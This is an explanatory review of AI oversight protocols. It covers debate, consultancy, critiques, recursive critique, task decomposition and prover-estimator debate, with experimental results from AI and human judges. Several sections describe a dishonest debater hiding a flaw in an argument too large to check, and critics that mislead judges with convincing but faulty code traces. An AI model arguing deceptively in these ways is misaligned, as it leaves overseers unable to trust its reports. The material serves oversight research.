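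The judge had little influence on any of the results for disagreement resolution. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. This explains why the protocol suits a weak judge, but it also means the judge is close to simply deferring to the consultants. Making the consultants more persuasive had no consistent effect. When one of them could choose from two or four drafts, accuracy on GPQA varied between 67% and 71%.

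Jiang and colleagues also added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges on each dataset by how well they answered alone. This comparison used only the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each dataset, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. This agrees with the theorem, but very small differences can decide the ranking. On GPQA, Gemma 3 4B counts as stronger than GPT-4o mini because it answered two more of the 126 questions correctly. But Gemma was right in 50.0% of debates, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4o mini, and it gained far more from disagreement resolution. How well a judge answers questions alone may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can follow a debate.

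## Is a single critique as good as a debate?

In the most direct comparison so far, AI judges that read one critique of an answer did as well as judges that read a debate about it. But the critique helped only some judges, and the critics in that experiment had no incentive to mislead.

### Critiques of summaries and code

Years before this comparison, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques help people find flaws. They asked labelers, people paid to evaluate model outputs, to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labelers also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These labelers listed about 50% more flaws than those working alone.

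A longer list could just mean that labelers accepted bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers considered 71% of the flaws on the assisted lists valid, compared with 73% on the unassisted ones. The share of invalid flaws therefore hardly changed, but their number rose with the length of the lists, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

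Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code instead of summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that people rated highly. Most of its training material came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into working code and described them. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

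CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and their reviews were about as thorough. A critic that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but didn't know which setting would be best for training.

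In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that a labeler had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did this for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection probably explains some of the difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

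Neither experiment can rank critique against debate, since neither included a debate. They also measured how many flaws people found rather than how often people reached the right verdict. A reviewer who finds more real bugs may also reject more good programs because of invented ones. McAleese and colleagues warned that a single critique might be much weaker than consultancy or debate, which give a model several chances to explain a problem to the judge.

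### Adding a critic to open consultancy

Elasky and colleagues tested this in 2026 with AI judges on 976 competitive programming problems, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and has to produce the next grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the strong model's answer, and ruled it right or wrong.

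Each judge worked under four protocols:

- **Answer only:** the judge read the answer with no arguments about it.
- **Open consultancy:** the model that wrote the answer also defended it.
- **Critique:** a second copy of the strong model said whether it agreed with the answer, and why.
- **Full debate:** after the critique, both copies argued for two rounds.

Open consultancy was the main baseline. The critic could agree with the answer, unlike OpenAI's critics, whose task was to find flaws. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally.

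| Strong model | Judge | Task | Answer only | Open consultancy | Critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
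| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. For the larger Qwen pair, the researchers report the 7-point gain they got with a simpler judge prompt, so their overall range is 7 to 16. The last two pairings showed no effect, although the tests could have missed a gain smaller than 3 to 5 points. The choice of score doesn't explain the pattern, because balanced accuracy also rose by 13 to 14 points in the first three pairings and hardly changed in the other two.

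Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. The table shows the mistakes Opus 4.5 made on 119 of the puzzles.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19 | 25 |
| Open consultancy | 33 | 3 |
| Full debate | 22 | 1 |

Open consultancy corrected most of the mistaken rejections but added 14 mistaken acceptances. The critic then removed 11 of those without making the judge reject more correct answers.

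### Why did the critic help only some judges?

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

The next table shows how the five pairings did on both. The critic's lead is its macro-F1, calculated from the published counts of its verdicts, minus the judge's score when the judge sees only the answer. The other columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the program on an example, when it reached a correct verdict.

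| Strong model and judge | Critic's lead (points) | Checked in open consultancy | Checked with critique | Checked in full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +18 | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +19 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | −6 | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1 | 67% | 25% | 53% |

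Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two. The judges in those two pairings checked much less once a critic was present.

Debate helped in only three of the pairings, even though the strong model in every pairing was better at checking answers than at finding them, as models often are. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone, but classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. This advantage should let a critic catch mistakes that it would have made itself, but it did not predict whether debate would help.

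The rule fails because the judge also gets to check a finished answer. As critic, gpt-oss-120B correctly assessed 80% of the programs, though it could solve only 68% of the problems. But gpt-oss-20B, judging the same programs without help, correctly assessed 83%. Although the larger model was the better programmer, it was no better as a critic at checking programs than the judge was alone, and a critic that checks better than it solves is of no use to a judge that already checks just as well.

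### An objection that worked and one that failed

Both conditions hold in a problem called "Construct a tree". Given a number of nodes, *n*, and a target, *s*, the program has to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The proposed program rejected targets below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, for example, the smallest total is five, because the root's subtree contains three nodes and each of the two leaves counts as one.

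When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, read the program alone, it retraced the examples from the problem statement, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge recalculated it, tried three nodes with a target of three, and saw that the program would build a tree with a total of five, so it correctly rejected the program. *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that the judge needed only one specific claim it could check, without the critic having to solve a new problem or the judge having to become an expert programmer.

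In another problem, the program gave the right result for every input except zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic, gpt-oss-120B, identified zero as the failing input but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly wrote in its table of checks that the program had a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that debate worked better for the stronger judges in their own experiment because those judges could reason well enough to learn from conflicting arguments.

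### Do the judges really check?

The checking rates are less reliable than the scores. The model Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and decided whether each judge had done its own work, and no person verified a sample of those decisions. Each rate comes from 51 to 89 verdicts, so the margin of error is 10 to 13 points. That is too small to explain a fall from 82% to 16%, but a bias in how Claude Opus reads different models' writing could distort comparisons between judges.

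A later analysis by the same team gives a stronger reason for doubt. It compared the judges' recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge classifies correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for gpt-oss, where the judge supposedly ignored the critic's evidence, from 0.903 to 0.564. Some drop is expected because critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers concluded that the judges were likely approving whatever the critic said much of the time, despite instructions to verify it.

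This is compatible with a checking rate of 98%, because that figure covers only correct verdicts, and a judge can check superficially and still reach the same verdict as the critic. In the three successful pairings, the judge's final score was also within three points of the critic's. An overseer could have got nearly the same results by using the critic's verdict without a judge.

So the critic's lead over the judge is the better supported of the two conditions. Whether the judge also has to check is harder to establish, because both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings. Separating them would require a pairing of a good critic with a judge that doesn't check, or of a weak critic with a judge that does.

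### What did the rebuttals add?

Rebuttals made no measurable difference to the scores in the three successful pairings. With Gemini, the judge gave the same verdict after a critique as after a full debate on 119 of 120 puzzles. With Opus, the judge changed 7 of 119 verdicts, four from acceptance to rejection and three the other way. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge changed fewer than 4% of its verdicts.

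The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, was easier to sway. After the rebuttals, it accepted 104 programs it had rejected and rejected 28 it had accepted. About as many of these changes were wrong as right, and its score did not improve.

On these tasks, an answer, one critique and a verdict were enough to get the whole gain. Excluding the cost of writing the answer, a Gemini puzzle cost about $0.13 with a critique, $0.22 with open consultancy and $0.49 with a full debate. The critique was both cheaper and more accurate than the baseline.

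The experiment's design may have limited how much the rebuttals could help. Neither side could change its position during the debate, and the critic had given its reasons before the first rebuttal. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposed grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again to show the mistake, but the critic repeated its claim. A rebuttal like this can help only if the judge checks the grid.

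Models might also learn to make better use of rebuttals in training, a possibility that *When does debate help a weak judge?* leaves open.

### How much depends on prompts, judges and answer keys?

The size of debate's advantage depends heavily on how well the judge does without it. The original prompt for programs told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example and look for a specific input that made the program fail. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's score in open consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774 but hardly changed its score in debate.

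One problem was that the judge, under pressure to find a failing input, sometimes made one up. In one debate, both models correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a supposed bug that the line of code just above prevented.

However, the simpler prompt lowered scores for the judge gpt-oss-20B under all four protocols, partly because the judge more often gave verdicts in a format the software couldn't read. Debate had no significant advantage in that pairing with either prompt.

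Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge had an even greater effect than changing the prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Open consultancy | Critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

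The scores with a critic stay between 0.833 and 0.847 in every row, while the scores without one vary by more than 0.12. With the better judge and the simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy shrinks to 0.019, which is not significant, but a critique still beats the answer alone by 0.057. Most of the large gain in the first row therefore came from the judge doing badly alone, partly because of its instructions.

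The team later added three pairings on olympiad mathematics, which show the same problem with baselines. Debate beat open consultancy for gpt-oss, by 0.746 to 0.682, but only because consultancy made the judge worse than the 0.750 it scored with the answer only. The larger Qwen pair did benefit, scoring 0.641 with the answer only, 0.709 with a critique and 0.690 after a full debate. Mathematics is also an awkward test for critics, because models often reached the right final number through faulty reasoning. A critic that correctly objects to the reasoning is then wrong according to the answer key.

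Bad answer keys may have reversed an earlier result. Elasky and Nakasako's previous experiments, in which debate usually lost to consultancy, included a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench. On those tasks, judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers after debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues now blame this on the dataset, in which they found problems with 646 of 1,140 tasks. In one task, the program must return every date from a start day to an end day, including both. From 1 to 10 January is ten dates, but the test counts nine as correct. A judge who accepts a program that returns ten is right but is scored as having accepted a wrong answer.

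The researchers argue that such errors harm debate more than other protocols because a critic can win by exploiting them. That is plausible, but a careful judge who reads only the answer should also score worse on a broken test. Repeating the debates on the corrected tasks would show how much of the earlier loss came from the answer key.

Every judge in the main comparison also came from the same family of models as its critic. The two may share blind spots, so a critic from another developer might catch more, though the judge might find an unfamiliar critic harder to follow. All of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike research proposals and experimental plans.

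### Is this still a debate?

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the protocol is a grader with extra assistance. The critic may agree with the proposer, which a debater in the adversarial version can't do. The researcher thought scalable oversight needed to test the adversarial version, not only ways to assist a grader.

Elasky and Nakasako accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They chose a cooperative form to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, since the proposer in both defends an answer it has chosen. They also described a way to add competition in training. If the two models disagreed, one would gain and the other would lose. Neither would gain from agreeing, and both would lose if they agreed on a wrong answer. The team hopes to train models under these rules and under strict win-or-lose rules.

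The objection limits what the experiment can show about debate. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for models that might argue for a false answer if rewarded for it. These critics were trying to be correct, but they still objected to some right answers. Mistaken objections made up fewer than 2% of all their verdicts on the puzzles and 3% to 11% on programs. Most of the mistaken objections to programs that the researchers examined relied on a faulty trace of the code, which can look convincing to a judge that can't run it. A critic rewarded for getting answers rejected would have a reason to make more mistaken objections, and the fall in recall when critics were wrong suggests that judges would often believe them. The proposer's rebuttal might then matter more than it did here, because it would be the judge's only warning that the trace was wrong.

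What the procedure is called matters less to someone who wants to check answers today. One critique is worth having if a well-meaning critic is better than the judge at checking answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing whether the critic is better on a small set of problems with known answers, and skipping the critic if it isn't.

### Critiques of critiques

A critique can be wrong, but another model or person could criticise it in turn. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose repeating this as often as necessary, on the theory that each critique is easier to assess than the work it criticises. For example, a critique of a long mathematical proof has already identified the steps that matter, so assessing the critique takes less work than reviewing the whole proof.

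The researchers tested the idea on 32 graduates, using five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two of those answers with their reasoning, then wrote a critique, which consisted of a comparison and their own answer. A further participant read two critiques along with the original answers and gave their own answer.

That last ruling takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the ruling itself. The researchers therefore compared it with two votes that take about the same effort, one among independent answers and one among critiques.

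| Questions | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques scores 12 to 24 points higher than a single answer. More than half of that gain disappears in every row when the comparison is a vote among answers. The lead shrinks further, to between zero and four points, when the comparison is a vote among critiques. One question is worth 1.6 points, so only the lead in mathematics exceeds two questions. Reading other people's reasoning does seem to help, but there is little evidence that a second level of critique adds more.

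Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge AI models' answers and critiques on mathematics questions that most of the participants found too hard. Participants scored 43.8% alone and 68.8% when they saw two answers from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, above the model's own 63.3%. Adding the model's critiques raised their score to 70.3%, but adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%. With a smaller Qwen model, scores were lower and also fell at this last level. The drops may be chance, since they were only three questions with the larger model and one with the smaller, but the results don't show that each extra level makes judging easier. When AI models also did the judging, the researchers found them notably limited at the higher levels.

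None of these tests included a debate or a consultancy. The closest comparison would give a judge who has read one critique either a reply from the proposer or a second critic's assessment of the first critique, with both the same length. The results would matter most in cases where the first critique is wrong.

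## Can task decomposition be tested against the other protocols?

Testing decomposition against the other protocols looks feasible, but no published study appears to have run direct questioning, consultancy, debate, critique and decomposition on the same questions. The first four end with a judge ruling on a proposed answer. Decomposition instead builds an answer from smaller ones, so a comparison would need longer questions than most experiments use and a way to turn the resulting answer into a verdict.

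### How the pieces become an answer

In iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues start with a model that answers at random. Its replies to a person's subquestions are useless at first, so the person can answer only questions simple enough to manage alone. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then pass simple subquestions to the model and answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. Nobody has to supply correct answers to the hard questions. The method depends on the person and several copies of the model together doing at least slightly better than one copy alone.

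One test task is to find where an item ends up after 40 repeats of the same shuffle. The questioner can split this by asking where the item is after 20 repeats, and then where an item starting from that place would be after 20 more. The questioner keeps splitting these questions until each covers a single shuffle, which the questioner can look up.

On five such tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did all the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show that people can split real problems.

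Recursive debate uses the same tree of subquestions but visits only part of it. One debater answers the question and splits the answer into subclaims. The opponent disputes one subclaim, the first debater splits that one, and they continue until the disputed subclaim is small enough for the judge to check.

### Eighty-five steps or four

Suppose the town wants to know how many passengers all its ferries carried in a year. It has four boats, each boat serves four routes, and the records give the tickets for each route by quarter. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 counts. Combining them takes 21 sums: 16 to total each route on each boat, four to total each boat and one to total the fleet.

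Full decomposition requires all 85 steps. A model trained by amplification can skip most of them on a new question because it has already learned to answer questions about a whole boat, though it had to learn to answer the lower-level questions first.

In a recursive debate, the first debater claims a total of 52,000 and gives a figure for each boat. The opponent disputes the figure for one boat, then one route, then one quarter. The judge checks that three lists of four numbers add up and counts the tickets for that quarter. In their work on recursive critique, Wen and colleagues call this depth-first search and contrast it with the breadth-first search of decomposition. Only the judge is sure to save work, because the opponent has to know which figure is false, and finding out may take all 64 counts.

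The number of steps matters because errors build up. If ten independent steps are each 95% accurate, all ten are correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 85 steps, all of them would be correct only about 1.3% of the time. Each step would have to be 99.88% accurate for the ferry total to be right nine times out of ten.

The debate has fewer steps that can go wrong. Suppose the claimed total is wrong because of one bad count. The judge reaches the right verdict if the opponent picks the right branch three times and the judge then counts correctly. If each of these four steps has a 95% chance of success, the judge reaches the right verdict 81% of the time, ignoring errors in the judge's addition.

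This example is a hard case for decomposition because every count has to be right. If the town had asked whether most routes gained passengers, a few wrong counts would rarely change the answer. Real errors are also not independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Decomposition assumes that someone can find useful subquestions and that their answers are reliable. Recursive debate assumes that the opponent can find the false subclaim. Beth Barnes argued in *Debate update* (2020) that this second assumption can fail, because a dishonest debater can make an argument so large that both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it. She called this the obfuscated arguments problem and saw no way to tell a certain class of these arguments from honest ones.

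For example, a fast test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into four ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent has run the test and knows that the claim is false, but has to guess which range to dispute, and then guess again when the debater divides that range.

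Decomposition has the same weakness. If copies of a model each searched a small range for a factor, nearly all of them would correctly report finding none, and the combined answer would be "prime".

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. At the last level of subclaims, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, and she loses reward if she gets its direction wrong.

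Suppose one of Alice's four subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again one level down, his error shrinks to about 6 points, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it. In an ordinary recursive debate with three levels, Bob would have to guess right three times, so he would catch her only once in 64 attempts.

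The protocol works well only for arguments that can survive a few errors, a property called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. Reversing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. For a sum of 99 figures, ρ = 99, because one wrong figure is enough to change the total.

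Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument wins, and that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. If Alice knows the truth but can support it only with an unstable argument, the protocol rejects her. The bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims, so it is practical only for a few subclaims. The factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest proving mathematical subclaims by machine and using debate for less exact ones.

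In October 2026, four of the same researchers published a successor protocol without the probability estimates. In the version by Li and colleagues, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of published papers support a claim, when most do not. She must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so one random check has at least a 25% chance of catching her, and ten independent checks have at least a 94% chance. If she claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, Bob might have to check all 50 to find an error, but he can win without doing so by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

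With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the whole tree would have 970,299 pieces to check. At ρ = 4, the number of debates needed is on the order of 4³ = 64. This theorem holds for each question, while the earlier one holds only on average. It still doesn't reduce the work of checking the exact ferry total, because a sum of four figures has ρ = 4 and there are also 4³ counts.

### One small test of prover-estimator debate

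In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used questions about QuALITY stories, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator at every step to give better probabilities and the prover at every fifth step to earn more reward.

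Training brought no steady improvement. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the story.

Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from reward, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence is thin. The smallest prover hardly changed from its starting point, so it never learned to respond to the incentives. The trees were shallow, none of the tests involved a deliberately hidden flaw, and even the largest model was small. The paper also names direct answering and ordinary recursive debate as baselines but reports no accuracy for either. As the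 researchers say, the results don't refute the protocol.

### What has decomposition been compared with?

Most experiments with decomposition compare it with an undivided version of the same task. An early large-scale example, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), applied a simplified form of amplification to whole books. It split the task in a way chosen in advance and trained on the smallest pieces first, then on larger ones.

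Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, ran the most informative test with people. They asked 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, to repair GPT-4's programs for 30 problems it had failed to solve. Some programs were in their original form, while others had been reorganised by a model into small functions, each with a described purpose, without changing what the program did on the tests. The study took 177 hours.

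| Programmers | Repaired, original program | Repaired, split program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Each group repaired ten more of the 30 programs when a model had split them into parts, and non-experts also worked about three times as fast. Splitting made little difference on easy problems, as one would expect if it helps by making long tasks manageable. The model, which had learned from examples of splits that helped or hindered earlier programmers, produced more helpful splits than a fixed rule or a simple prompt did. People did no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two splits (49.5% correct), while GPT-4 with examples picked it 78.1% of the time.

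This is good evidence that splitting helps people fix programs, but weaker evidence that it helps people judge them. Every program in the human test was wrong, so nobody had to decide whether to accept one. The method also split a finished answer, which the programmer could still read in full, whereas amplification splits the question and passes the pieces to separate workers.

The researchers did test AI judges on whether programs were correct. On one set of problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy in judging GPT-4's programs rose from 6.1% to 22.4% when the task was split. These figures are strangely low for a yes-or-no question. They match 6 and 22 out of 98, and 98 of the set's 120 original programs failed their tests, so they probably measure the share of faulty programs that the judge caught. If so, splitting helped GPT-3.5 catch more faulty programs, but the scores don't show whether GPT-3.5 also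 rejected more working ones.

The study did not include a debate about the program or a critique of it. The main comparisons of debate, in turn, did not test task decomposition. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their method could in principle cover iterated amplification, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues listed it among the alternatives to debate, but neither team ran it. Jiang and colleagues compared only debate and disagreement resolution, because both are multi-turn conversations.

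The usual test questions partly explain the gap. A grade-school mathematics problem or a two-option question about a story can be split into only a few pieces, so decomposition has little chance to help. On longer questions, decomposition takes more work as the number of pieces grows, and a comparison at a single length could favour either protocol. Researchers also have to decide who splits the question and who answers the pieces. If a strong model does both, any gain may come from the model's knowledge rather than from the split.

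### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test could use every protocol to estimate the probability that a proposed answer is correct. A strong model would write the answers, and the experimenter would select equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Four sets of questions would cover the main cases.

| Questions | Example | Why include them? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact totals | Did the ferries carry 52,000 passengers? | One wrong piece changes the answer |
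| Majorities | Did most of the ferry routes gain passengers? | A few wrong pieces rarely matter |
| Long programs | Does this program pass its hidden tests? | The work is realistic and a computer can check it |
| Hidden flaws | Is this 200-digit number prime? | Debaters can know a claim is false without finding the flaw |

The totals and majorities should come in versions with 4, 16 and 64 pieces, to show how each protocol performs as the question grows. The programs could be the longest solutions to the problems that Elasky and colleagues used. For the prime numbers, both debaters but not the judge would receive the result of the fast test.

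The judge should be the same smaller model throughout. It could read any part of the source, but only up to a fixed limit that would be too small for the longest questions. A pilot should confirm that the strong model is better than the judge at checking answers, since Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when this was true.

The judge would then work under six conditions:

1. It reads what it can and decides alone.
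2. The strong model defends its answer (open consultancy).
3. A second copy of the strong model writes one critique.
4. Two copies hold a recursive debate, and the judge checks the last disputed piece.
5. The strong model splits the question, fresh copies answer the pieces without seeing the proposed answer, and the judge combines the results and compares them with that answer.
6. A fresh copy answers the whole question again without splitting it, and the judge compares the two answers.

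The sixth condition controls for the extra attempt that decomposition gives the judge. Decomposition would need to beat this condition to provide evidence that splitting the task helps. Repeating the fifth condition with copies of the judge answering the pieces would show how much the result depends on the strong model's knowledge.

The experimenter could test each protocol with three different budgets for the number of words the judge reads, allow any division of those words within a protocol, and record all the text the models process. The results would show whether decomposition needs a large budget to work well.

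Balanced accuracy would be a suitable main score. With 400 answers in each set, the margin of error on a score of 80% is about four points either way. A second round could use the agent score difference. In decomposition, every copy that answers a subquestion would then need to know which final answer, true or false, it is supposed to support. Otherwise the test would assume that the copies are honest while allowing that the debaters might lie.

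If errors build up as the arithmetic suggests, debate's lead over decomposition on exact totals should grow as the number of pieces rises from 4 to 64, and should be smaller on majorities. On the prime numbers, both protocols should often accept false claims. Prover-estimator debate would be worth adding there, although it may also give little credit to true claims argued range by range, because a single factor in any range would disprove them.

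## Do results from AI judges hold for human judges?

Human judges, like AI judges, are usually more accurate after a debate than after assigned consultancy, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the earlier experiments. Whether judges do better with a debate than with no help depends heavily on what they already know, and AI judges often know answers that people don't. The same debates can therefore make people more accurate and an AI judge less accurate, even if both respond to arguments in much the same way.

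Researchers mostly use AI judges for practical reasons. Elasky and colleagues point out that labels from people are expensive and that researchers often have to collect them outside the training run. Human judging is also slow. In one study, 896 sessions took people about 11 minutes each, or roughly 164 hours in total. A model can also judge the same debate twice, with the speeches in a different order, without remembering the first reading.

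People and models could differ as judges. A person may hold strong beliefs about the question, skim the speeches or get tired. A model processes every word, but its training data may have included the test question or the facts behind it.

### 507 people and ten unfamiliar topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. Each development had ten subtopics, each with one true and one false statement. The researchers wrote the statements, and no domain expert checked them.

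Participants reported what they believed before seeing any arguments. For example, they first said whether humans had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights (true), or that it funded exploratory research and gave up (false). Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably choose the false statement.

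In the debate condition, participants then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each speech was limited to 100 words. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. In the consultancy condition, a single copy of Opus 4.5 defended an assigned statement and participants could question it. Each person took part in only one condition. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed some at random to balance the beliefs, and also removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, so the results describe fairly attentive readers.

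Only 172 of the 507 were in the two conditions that matter most here, 92 in debate and 80 in consultancy. The table compares them with AI judges that weren't told what to believe. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show how often judges gave up a right answer or corrected a wrong one.

| Judge | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
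|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.30% | 57.61% | 10.5% | 35.2% |
| People | Assigned consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Assigned consultancy | 84.38% | 76.56% | 13.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 1.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.36% | 84.85% | 6.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.84% | 91.33% | 6.1% | 62.5% |
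| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.0% | 42.9% |

Debate significantly improved the accuracy of people (p = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after a debate, but the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068). The accuracy of the other three models did not change significantly.

### How much comes from the starting point?

People began with 41% of their answers right and the models with 85% or more, so people had many more wrong answers to correct and far fewer right answers to abandon. The last two columns of the table take this into account, and on those measures people and models look more alike. After a debate, people and Claude Sonnet 4 both abandoned about one in ten of their right answers. People corrected twice as large a share of their wrong answers as Sonnet did, but Sonnet had only 28 to correct, so that difference could be chance.

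If people had started with Sonnet's accuracy and changed their answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen from about 85% to 81%. If Sonnet had started at 41% and kept its own rates, its accuracy would have risen to 47%. So the starting accuracy alone can determine whether debate appears to help or harm. This calculation is rough, because when a judge already knows most of the answers, the remaining questions are probably the hardest.

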